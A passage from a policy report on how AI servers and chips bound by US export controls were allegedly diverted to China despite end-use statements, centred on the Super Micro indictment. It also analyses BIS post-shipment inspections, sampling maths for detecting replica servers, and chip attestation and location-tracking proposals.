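The location of goods has proved the easiest part of a certificate to check, at least for goods with serial numbers. In 2015 the Czech Republic sold seven military helicopters to the Emirates on condition that the Emirates not transfer them. UN investigators later obtained a purchase contract from an armed force in eastern Libya and matched the serial numbers of all seven. The match showed that the helicopters were no longer with their declared owner, so the investigators did not need to know what anyone intended.

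Officials can check identity earlier and more cheaply, often with a phone call or a search of a company register. These checks work well against forgers but badly against a real company fronting for somebody else, because a register may show when the company began and who its directors are, but not who is paying for the order.

None of the cases above was discovered by checking what the weapons were used for. This is partly because researchers start with a weapon in the wrong hands and work backwards, so they would miss a police force that kept its rifles but used them for something it had promised not to do. An inspector would have the same problem, because every rifle would still be in the armoury.

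Purpose is even harder to check for AI servers. A rifle has few uses, and a government can rule some of them out in a sentence, but a server has many. Suppose a university certifies that it will use 100 servers for medical research, and its physicists then use them to simulate explosions. If the stated purpose is binding, any non-medical job breaches the certificate. A broader purpose, such as "scientific research", would cover the simulations, even if they were for a weapon. Under the BIS-711 wording, a buyer must report any "material change of facts or intentions", which is more practical for a machine tool that does one job for ten years than for a server that can change jobs every hour.

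A declaration about a general-purpose model has the same weakness. A company could truthfully certify that it wants a model to summarise documents without revealing whether they are customer complaints or intercepted messages.

BIS seems to have moved away from a test based on purpose, perhaps for this reason. Its May 2025 guidance warned that training AI models for Chinese companies could require a licence if the seller had knowledge that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller could know who the customer was without knowing that. The November 2026 rule instead requires a licence, whatever the purpose, when the seller has knowledge that a data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another restricted country.

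The rule does depend on purpose in one exemption, which covers "commercial recommender systems" that choose what online shoppers and social media users see. A video company could use its rented chips to rank clips during the day and train a language model at night. Somebody would have to monitor the computing work to apply the exemption honestly, because a statement signed at the time of purchase would prove very little about how the chips are later used.

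AI usage policies depend heavily on the stated purpose, which is the hardest part of an end-use certificate to check. Most restrictions in the Gemma and Llama policies concern what people do with a model, and few concern who they are or where they run it. A declared location proves little for downloaded weights, because the files are easy to copy. A developer that wanted a certificate it could check would do better to require each hosting company to identify its largest customers and their owners, and to use the stated purpose mainly to decide which customers to question further.

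## How AI servers were diverted despite end-use statements

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected to Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips, with conspiring to send its servers to China. The customer had presented itself as the end user. Super Micro's compliance staff grew suspicious, held up shipments and inspected the customer's stock, but according to the indictment, the defendants got around each check.

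Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges, and no jury has heard the evidence. According to Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company is not a defendant.

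### A customer called Company-1

The indictment identifies the customer only as Company-1, a business in Southeast Asia. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had buyers in China and directed Company-1's executives to place the orders. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. Exporting these servers to China requires a US licence, which neither the defendants nor Super Micro had.

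Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a figure headlines often treat as the amount smuggled. The indictment's most specific claim is that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, or roughly $25 million a day. Prosecutors also allege that "massive quantities" went there over the whole period, so they presumably believe the total is well above $510 million. The shipments that spring may have been rushed because a rule requiring licences for advanced chips in Southeast Asia was due to take effect on May 15. The Commerce Department announced only on May 13 that it would drop the rule.

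Accounts differ on when the scheme began. Freifeld (2026), in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, dates it to around 2024. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) dates it to October 2023, when the United States widened its controls on AI chips.

Company-1 was too large for Super Micro to overlook. Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* that Company-1 became one of Super Micro's 15 biggest buyers. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), it accounted for 5% of what Super Micro earned over the two years.

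### How the orders got past the compliance team

Super Micro had to approve each allocation of servers internally. Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives obtained approval with false records and messages that described Company-1 as the end user. Unlike IVH Trading, the supposed Ukrainian broker on the forged Burkina Faso certificate, Company-1 did order, pay for and receive the goods, but the claim that it would keep them was false.

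The compliance team put holds on shipments and started audits as Company-1's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly took steps to have the holds removed. Chang also allegedly helped produce false lease agreements, which suggested that Company-1 had enough data centre space for everything it was buying.

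The false leases addressed one of the red flags on the Bureau of Industry and Security's list, a customer with nowhere to run its machines. A lease is weak evidence because it is easy to fake. Calling the landlord or checking the electricity bills would have been better, since neither depends on the customer's own documents.

In August 2025, Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. The auditors recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of Super Micro's products, and that the real machines were already in China. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access. One auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, according to the indictment as reported by EconoTimes.

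The count may well have been accurate, since the warehouse could have held 2,107 replicas, but the auditors could not tell from it whether the servers worked. Running that many real servers would take some 21 megawatts, far more than a warehouse normally has. Storage should itself have raised questions, because AI servers lose value quickly and a genuine data centre company wants them running. If the auditors had switched on a few machines at random, the replicas would have failed immediately. Even that test would have come about three months too late to stop the spring shipments.

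The defendants allegedly reused some of the replicas when the Commerce Department came to check on Company-1's purchases in December 2025. On December 18, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing the warehouse. They unpacked the replicas, loosened labels and serial number stickers with a hair dryer, attached them elsewhere, and put the replicas back into Super Micro's boxes. EconoTimes reports that Sun also allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer.

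Prosecutors call this an attempt to pass the inspection, so the replicas may not have fooled the federal officials. But the defendants evidently knew when the officials were coming and had time to prepare. They also had to produce matching serial numbers, which suggests they expected the inspectors to check labels and little else.

### Where the defendants and the company stand

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, one more than the original indictment had charged. China Economic Review lists them as conspiracies to break export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His plea was part of a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). EconoTimes reports that the deal requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that a judge will sentence him on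 September 8, 2027.

The plea is strong evidence that a conspiracy existed and that Sun was part of it. It is weaker evidence against Liaw, who can argue that Sun is helping the prosecution in the hope of a lighter sentence. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and left the company's board. His trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, as Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. EconoTimes has since reported a court date of May 3, 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, is still at large.

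Super Micro describes itself as a victim. In August 2026 its board finished an investigation that found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known about the alleged scheme. The finding does not cover Liaw, who had already left. The company also took action against employees in sales, technical support and business development, dismissing some for breaking company policies or its code of conduct. This suggests that the problems went beyond the three defendants, though it does not establish that these employees knew about the diversion. According to Gerut, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US public companies, has demanded documents about Super Micro's customers.

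In 2024, while the alleged scheme was under way, Super Micro's auditor, EY, resigned, and a board member reviewed 11 export transactions that EY had identified. She found no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to evade export controls or knew of any diversion. National Law Review's *Super Micro’s Export Control Issues* (2026) points out that the review focused largely on shipments that might have involved Russia.

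Even a random sample of that size could easily have missed Company-1. If one in 20 export transactions involved Company-1, a random sample of 11 would miss it about 57% of the time (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). The clean result in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that the company's controls worked.

### Other prosecutions

In several other cases, the buyer or destination looked acceptable on paper. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, served as the buyer for chips bound for China. The indictment accuses four people of falsifying paperwork and creating fake contracts (Brodkin, 2025, *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*).

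In the Houston case, a businessman named Hsu and his company, Hao Global, admitted their part in a scheme that sent chips to China and elsewhere. They received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors allege that workers at a US warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with ones bearing the name SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist.

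The owner of Earthmade Computer, a California technology company, has been arrested and faces charges over a larger amount, $300 million in servers allegedly smuggled to China, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. Taiwanese prosecutors have indicted nine people, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they consider the central figure, according to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026).

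| Case | Buyer or cover on paper | Alleged route to China | Scale | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro, New York | Company-1 as end user | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | A property company | Malaysia and Thailand | 400 older A100 chips, with newer ones intercepted | Four people charged in November 2025 |
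| Hao Global, Houston | False labels and shipping papers | US warehouses | At least $160 million exported or attempted | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty, two others charged |
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles | Customers in Southeast Asia | Singapore and Malaysia | At least 20 shipments | Two people charged in August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer, California | — | — | More than $300 million | Owner charged in autumn 2026 |
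| Keelung, Taiwan | Sales that led through third countries | Japan and Indonesia | 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips | Nine people indicted in August 2026 |

Prosecutors seldom reveal what first alerted them. The Los Angeles case is a rare public example of an official checking a buyer's statement. Reuters reported in 2025 that ALX Solutions had named a customer in Singapore for an order worth more than $28 million. A US export control officer there could not confirm that the chips had arrived, and found that the customer did not exist at its listed address. EconoTimes notes that the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States, because exports to Singapore and Malaysia did not then require a licence.

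The payments in the Houston case suggest that a supplier could also ask a new customer with no obvious source of income to show how it is financing a large order. A seller paid by an American or Malaysian front company sees nothing unusual, but the front company's bank can see that the funds came from China. The customer could still give a false answer, but it would then have to deceive its bank as well as the supplier.

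Even a manufacturer whose staff were all honest would have to deal with buyers who are not, and some alleged schemes involved Super Micro's products but none of its employees. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* describes a separate indictment, filed a week after Liaw's, against outsiders who allegedly tried to send the company's servers to China. Super Micro is not charged in that case either.

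### How TSMC's chips reached Huawei

The factory that makes a chip can also receive a false statement about the customer. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), a foundry that makes chips other companies design, stopped supplying the Chinese technology company Huawei in September 2020 because of US export controls. Four years later, the research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a piece of silicon that TSMC had made.

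Press reports in October 2024 traced the silicon to an order from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and said TSMC had stopped shipping to the company. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The United States put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited government sources who said TSMC had made more than 2 million of these pieces, called dies, for Huawei. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, put the number at nearly 3 million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C processor uses two dies, so 2 million would be enough for about a million of them before losses in assembly.

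TSMC had one advantage over a server manufacturer like Super Micro because a foundry works from the chip's design and so knows how large and complex the chip is. Super Micro could learn Company-1's intentions only by investigating the company. Even if nothing in the design named Huawei, TSMC could have asked why a fairly small designer needed so many large AI dies.

The US government's response used this advantage. Under a rule from January 2025, a foundry must presume that an advanced chip is subject to the AI controls. It can overcome this presumption if, for example, an approved packaging company attests that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule still relies on an attestation, but the attestation comes from a company other than the customer and concerns a number that an engineer can check.

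### Nvidia's own checks

Nvidia usually sells its chips to manufacturers such as Super Micro, so it relies heavily on other companies to know who the final customers are. But it has great influence over those companies because its chips are scarce.

Nvidia called reports of this kind of smuggling "far-fetched" in December 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Super Micro Co-Founder Charged With Smuggling $2.5 Billion of AI Tech*. Cameras recorded Sun with the hair dryer that same month. After the indictment, Nvidia called unlawful diversion "a losing proposition across the board" and said it works with customers and the government on compliance and gives no service or support to diverted systems, as quoted in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*.

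Losing support makes a diverted server less valuable, because the owner has to handle repairs and faults alone. But if buyers placed orders worth hundreds of millions of dollars within a few weeks, as prosecutors allege, losing support did not deter them.

According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence over smuggling by October 2026. The Taiwanese indictment alleges that one of Nvidia's own managers took part in the scheme. Prosecutors are seeking a five-year prison sentence for him on charges of forgery and breach of trust. If they are right, the scheme also deceived Nvidia, and its internal controls were as vulnerable to an insider as Super Micro's.

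Super Micro's shareholders have also sued, claiming that a former executive, who is married to Nvidia's former sales chief, controlled Super Micro's supply of Nvidia chips and must have known about the alleged sales. She says that allocating chips to customers was not part of her job, and Super Micro also denies that she controlled the allocation. Nvidia declined to comment for *Ex-Super Micro exec married to Nvidia’s former sales chief says she took* (Gerut, 2026). On November 30, Nvidia announced plans for a new compliance officer who will report to its chief executive and board.

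### What would have stopped the diversion?

Better research into buyers would have exposed the crudest schemes. A supplier could easily have discovered that Janford Realtor had no obvious use for AI chips, or that ALX's customer was not at its address. The same research might have cleared Company-1, because the supplier would have had to find out who was going to use the servers, and the only people who knew had reason to lie.

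Super Micro's compliance team had enough information to stop shipments but allegedly could not prevent them from resuming. Prosecutors say the scheme was meant to "drive sales and generate revenues". It is unclear whether the insiders earned commissions on these orders, but Liaw had another reason to want higher revenue because he and his spouse owned 2.6% of the company. He was also a co-founder and board member, so a compliance officer who blocked a top-15 customer was opposing him too.

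A company can reduce this pressure by letting only people outside the sales organisation lift a hold, and by sending disputed cases to independent directors. Super Micro has appointed a chief compliance officer since the indictment. According to Gerut, she reports to the general counsel, who reports to the chief executive. This keeps her separate from the sales staff, but the chief executive is still responsible for revenue.

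In the August audit, the people under investigation allegedly helped choose the auditor and controlled what the auditor saw. An outside firm chosen by the compliance team and reporting directly to the board would have been harder to influence. The Bureau of Industry and Security already suggests independent auditors for data centres. But independence alone would not have been enough, because the conspirators allegedly prepared the same replicas for Commerce Department inspectors, who were independent of Company-1. An auditor also needs to arrive with little warning and examine something a replica cannot imitate, such as a running server.

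### How many chips are diverted?

There is no official count of AI chips smuggled into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand into the country in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked mainly from press reports and other public evidence. In July 2025, the Financial Times concluded from sales contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the deals that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced processors had reached China in the previous three months.

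The Super Micro allegations allow a rough comparison with Grunewald and Fist's estimates. If a server with eight chips costs between $300,000 and $500,000, then $510 million would buy about 1,000 to 1,700 servers, or 8,000 to 14,000 chips. At the same prices, all of Company-1's purchases would come to between 40,000 and 67,000 chips over two years. If most of them went to China, this one customer received roughly a seventh to a quarter of Grunewald and Fist's one-year median each year. The bottom of their range then looks too low, although much of the diversion may have happened in 2025, after the period they studied.

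These figures should not be added together, because the Financial Times looked at roughly the same months in which prosecutors say $510 million of servers went to China, and it may have counted some of the same machines. The estimates exclude chips that stay in a declared data centre while a Chinese company rents them, as well as the dies that TSMC made for Sophgo. Those dies far outnumber the smuggled chips, although a Huawei processor is less capable than a current Nvidia one.

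### The cases nobody caught

Prosecutions are a poor sample of what happens to exported servers. Every case in the table is an alleged or admitted failure, so these cases alone would suggest that end-use statements never work. Nvidia's data centre business took in about $115 billion in its 2025 fiscal year, and everything Company-1 bought in two years equals about 2% of that. Indictments don't cover the customers who install their servers where they promised to, who are presumably the majority, or any would-be smugglers who may give up when a seller asks for an address and a signature.

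The sample can also make the system look better than it is, because smugglers who are never caught leave no court record. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, called the Super Micro case a major success for federal law enforcement, and it did expose a very large alleged scheme. Together, the New York, Houston and Earthmade cases involve around $1 billion in servers and chips that prosecutors say the defendants diverted or tried to divert. The cases don't show what share of all diversion this represents. The true total would be about $2 billion if the authorities catch half of all diversion by value, and about $20 billion if they catch 5%.

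Some schemes are also easier to detect and prosecute than others. The American cases often involve a company, a warehouse or a defendant in the United States, where investigators can search premises and make arrests. If a foreign reseller buys from another foreign reseller and pays through foreign banks, prosecutors may have nobody within reach to charge. Chang has not appeared in court despite an indictment and a known place of residence. The proportion of prosecuted cases that involve American insiders is therefore a poor measure of how often smugglers need an American insider.

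A random sample of delivered servers would avoid most of these problems, because it would include servers sold to honest buyers as well as to smugglers nobody suspects. The inspectors would have to choose the machines themselves and switch them on, or they might count replicas as servers that had not been diverted.

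## Inspections after delivery

If prosecutors are right about the replicas in Company-1's warehouse, the defendants expected inspectors to visit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,786 post-shipment verifications, or visits after delivery, in fiscal year 2025, along with 54 checks on buyers before their goods shipped, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS calls both kinds end-use checks.

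### How BIS checks a shipment

If an American manufacturer ships 500 AI servers to a data centre in Malaysia, a specialist at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides whether to propose an inspection. The specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers or destinations, then submits the chosen shipments for approval. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes this process in its review of checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023.

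Which shipments are chosen for inspection depends a lot on who is searching. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, which a senior official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back as far as five years. Most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't know about or use the document that sets BIS's priorities.

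BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and arranges the visit through the US embassy. American officials have no general right to enter a building in Malaysia, so they need cooperation from the government and the data centre. In China, they work under a 2004 understanding with the Ministry of Commerce, which can delay a visit by not scheduling it. Under a policy announced in October 2022, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS begins to put the company on its public Unverified List. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the much stricter Entity List. Asking for consent also warns the buyer that an inspector is coming.

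The visitor is usually an export control officer, a BIS employee posted to an embassy or consulate. Two agents based in the United States cover countries outside the officers' areas. The officer checks that the buyer can account for the goods and is using them as intended. Before the trip, specialists try to get the invoice, the air waybill and pictures of the product from the exporter, so the officer can compare them with what is on site. For the 500 servers, the officer would mostly need to find the machines and read their serial numbers.

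After the check, the officer recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the licence and the rules. "Unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't finish the check, for example because the buyer refused entry or could not be found.

An unfavourable result should lead to an investigation and put the company on an internal watch list, which flags its future licence applications. An unverified company also goes on the watch list, and BIS may add it to the Unverified List. Exporters can't use licence exceptions for a company on the Unverified List, and they must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence.

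Specialists did not always take these steps. Of 38 unfavourable checks, seven had no investigative lead. Fifteen of 94 unverified companies never reached the watch list, and one was added 706 days after the check closed. In another case, a company did not respond to BIS and had no office in Hong Kong, where the goods were supposedly going. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it.

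### Checks in China and Hong Kong

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found 642 post-shipment verifications for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. In 2024 there were 174, or about one for every 10,000 exports.

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the Russia audit because most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or pose little risk. The objection is fair, but even if most exports were excluded, the checks would cover only a small share of the rest. If only one export in 100 to China and Hong Kong deserved attention, 174 checks would cover about 1% of those.

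Auditors found that 99 of the 642 checks were still open. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and these 23 concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, 13 unsatisfactory checks had not led to any watch-list entries. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the case system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check.

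### How other inspection programs compare

The State Department licenses commercial arms exports and checks some of them through its Blue Lantern program. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other countries. Germany and Switzerland inspect some of the weapons their companies export.

| Program | Goods | Latest figures on checks | Results | Who visits |
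|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS end-use checks | Civilian and dual-use goods | 1,840 in 73 countries, fiscal 2025 | 5.6% unfavourable and 13.9% unverified among 676 Russia-related checks, fiscal 2022–23 | Export control officers for about 88% of checks; there were 11 in fiscal 2022–23 |
| Blue Lantern | Commercial arms exports | More than 390 started in 82 countries and more than 350 closed, fiscal 2025 | 27% unfavourable | US embassy staff |
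| Golden Sentry | Arms from the US government | — | More than 150 possible violations on file, February 2025 | Defense Department staff at embassies |
| German and Swiss inspections | Small arms (Germany), war materiel (Switzerland) | — | — | Officials of the exporting country |

The Blue Lantern figures, which include checks before shipment, come from a summary of the State Department's annual report by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The unfavourable share fell from more than one-third a year earlier, but it is hard to say whether buyers became more honest. The unfavourable rate in South and Central Asia rose from 16.7% to 50%, but the region accounted for only about 16 of the new checks, so a few cases could explain the change.

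Blue Lantern's 27% is more comparable to the 19.5% of BIS checks that were unfavourable or unverified than to the 5.6% that were unfavourable. The State Department's most common reason for an unfavourable finding was refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and BIS would normally call such a check unverified. Another five Blue Lantern findings cited insecure storage, which is a real problem for weapons but doesn't mean that anyone diverted them.

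Golden Sentry's inspectors examine sensitive items such as night vision devices in person, and the program also uses seals that can reveal whether someone has opened a container. Inspection is harder in a war. In January 2024 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely monitored equipment sent to Ukraine. The Intercept (2025) reported that later reviews found marked improvement after the United States added staff and expanded its monitoring.

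The follow-up to problems found in inspections is less encouraging. The State Department relies mainly on the Defense Department to spot violations of arms transfer agreements, according to GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025). Staff in the field use their own judgment about what to pass on. Although the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents, the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO also found that the State Department had not shared its findings with the officers abroad, who could have acted on them.

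The German and Swiss programs differ from that of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mainly in how officials get permission to visit. Germany gets a state buyer's consent in the end-use certificate for small arms, and made its first visit under this system in 2017, to India. Switzerland has demanded a similar right from the United Arab Emirates. A buyer that agrees to visits and then turns inspectors away has broken a promise it made to get the goods. BIS often has to negotiate access after the goods have left, when it has less leverage. An AI chip supplier could copy the German clause without waiting for a government, although the host country might still object to foreign officials joining the visit.

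Staffing limits how many inspections BIS can do. BIS, which had 11 officers, completed about 1,500 checks a year in fiscal 2022 and 2023. If the officers had done them all, each would have completed about 136 a year, or more than one every two working days, including travel. BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 585 in fiscal 2024, and Congress has since funded more export control officers. For some firearms checks, BIS has used staff from the International Trade Administration, the Commerce agency that promotes American exports. GAO warned that without guidance BIS could not be sure they were qualified or impartial.

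### Why a failure rate is not a diversion rate

Almost 20% of BIS's Russia-related checks, taken together, were not favourable, and BIS cited this as a sign that the checks work. The result is some evidence that specialists can pick out suspicious shipments. BIS looked where it expected trouble, so the figure does not show what share of all goods buyers diverted.

Suppose buyers divert 1,000 of 100,000 shipments, or 1%. Specialists use leads to choose 500 shipments to inspect, and find that 100 of them were diverted. The inspection failure rate is 20%, twenty times the true diversion rate. Better leads will raise the failure rate even if diversion stays the same, and if smugglers learn to stage a convincing warehouse, the rate will fall even if diversion gets worse.

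A random sample would give a better estimate. If BIS chose 300 AI server shipments at random and found no diversion, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%, provided that its inspectors could recognise diversion. Those 300 checks would equal about a sixth of the post-shipment verifications it completed in 2025. However, most of the visits would be to honest companies, while some suspicious buyers would go unvisited. Targeted checks are probably the better use of most officers' time, but BIS needs some random checks to learn how much diversion its targeting misses.

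The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, arguing that an arbitrary number would push staff to rush their inspections. The auditors replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan. They also found that BIS could not meaningfully measure how much the checks improve compliance.

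### How many servers to test

The same mathematics applies inside a single warehouse. Super Micro's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in the warehouse Company-1 rented. Suppose an inspector wants to know whether a warehouse of that size contains fakes but doesn't have time to test every server.

Let *d* be the fraction of servers that are fake and *s* the number the inspector tests at random. A single randomly chosen server is genuine with probability 1 − *d*. The chance that all *s* are genuine, so that the inspector misses every fake, is about (1 − *d*)ˢ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake, the inspector needs (1 − *d*)ˢ to be no more than 0.05. Solving for *s* gives

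*s* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*).

With *d* = 5%, this comes to 59 tests, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048.

| Share of fakes | Fakes among 2,107 servers | Tests for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1,054 | 5 |
| 10% | about 211 | 29 |
| 5% | about 105 | 59 |
| 1% | about 21 | 299 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of tests needed because it assumes the inspector could pick the same server twice. If the inspector never repeats a server, about 280 tests are enough for the last row. If only one server were fake, the inspector would have to test 2,002 of the 2,107 machines. But someone who has diverted a large order has to hide hundreds of missing servers, and a small sample is very likely to detect that. If every machine in the warehouse is a replica, the inspector needs only one proper test to discover it.

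The inspector has to sample serial numbers from the manufacturer's delivery list and ask the buyer to produce those servers. If the inspector picks from whatever is in the room, a buyer who has sold half the order can show the other half and pass. The inspector should also choose the numbers on the day of the inspection, because a buyer who knows them in advance needs to keep only those servers to pass.

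### When a larger sample does not help

The formula assumes that a test always detects a fake. If a test detects a fake only with probability *q*, the chance of missing every fake becomes about (1 − *dq*)ˢ. For example, if 5% of the servers are fake and a test detects one fake in ten, the inspector needs 598 tests instead of 59.

If inspectors check only the serial-number stickers, and the buyer has moved genuine stickers onto good replicas, *q* is zero. The chance of missing every fake is then 1ˢ, which is 1 for any number of tests. An inspector could match all 2,107 stickers to the shipping list in a warehouse without a single working server. This check would look more thorough than a sample of 59, but it would provide no evidence that the servers are real.

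Even the formula with *q* can overstate the chance of detection, because it treats each test as independent. Replicas from one workshop tend to look alike. If there is only a 10% chance that the inspector can recognise that workshop's replicas at all, inspecting more of them cannot raise the chance of detection above 10%.

### Tests a replica cannot pass

Inspectors can detect an empty case with a server label by trying to switch it on. If a team tests four servers at a time and each round takes 20 minutes, it can test 59 servers in five hours. It needs enough power for four machines, roughly 40 kilowatts at full load. Testing all 2,107 servers at that pace would take about 22 eight-hour days, so using a small sample makes this kind of inspection practical.

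A buyer could put a cheap computer inside the server's case, with fans that spin and a screen that lists eight Nvidia chips. The inspector could detect this by running a calculation that eight real chips finish in seconds and a cheap computer cannot finish in an hour. The test also catches a buyer who has removed the valuable chips and kept the rest of the server, but it does not show whether the chips are the same ones the manufacturer delivered.

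Cryptographic identities can distinguish real chips from replicas. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip during production and keeps a record of the matching public key. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature against the public key. A replica cannot produce the signature because it lacks the secret key. The number is new each time, so the buyer cannot replay an old answer. With eight chips per server, the inspector should find 16,856 different identities in the warehouse.

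A replica with an internet connection might still pass the test by relaying the random number to the real chip in another country and returning the real chip's signature. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the machine and blocking wireless signals during the test. Timing the response also helps, because a relay adds a delay.

### Locating a chip over the network

An inspector can check a chip's location remotely by timing its reply to a message. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a random number and receives the signed answer ten milliseconds later, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

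An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light does in fibre. A diverted chip can therefore appear farther from Singapore than it is, but not closer. Real connections are slower and less direct than this calculation assumes, so a chip that has not been diverted may also appear too far away. The method can tell Malaysia from Beijing if there are trusted servers nearby, but it is less useful close to a border.

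Nvidia has built software that could locate its chips after delivery. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* reports that the software uses the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data and can prove a chip's identity, instead of GPS. heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling* adds that the company intended to estimate location from communication delays. It also mentions that resellers in Asia reportedly remove physical trackers from shipments before sending the hardware on. A key inside the chip is much harder to remove than these trackers.

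Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, presenting it as a way for data centres to monitor the performance and health of their chips. The company confirmed that the software could indicate which country a chip was in but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia said that the service was optional and that customers would install the software themselves. It also said that its chips have no hardware tracking or kill switches.

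Optional software does little against smuggling, because a smuggler won't install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

This is a contractual demand, and since Nvidia sells many of its chips through server manufacturers, it may need those companies to pass the demand on to their customers. Unlike a ban on certain uses, it gives the supplier a way to notice a breach. If a neocloud has bought 4,000 chips and only 1,500 report to Nvidia, somebody can ask about the other 2,500. Some may be in storage or on an isolated network for good reasons. But a chip that fails to report is grounds for a visit, and the inspector would arrive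 with a list of the chips to look for.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon write some of these checks into law. In 2025, Reuters reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who once designed computer chips, had proposed that regulators require chips to confirm that they are where their export licences allow, and not to start up if they are unlicensed. The Chip Security Act, which Foster cosponsors, focuses on tracking.

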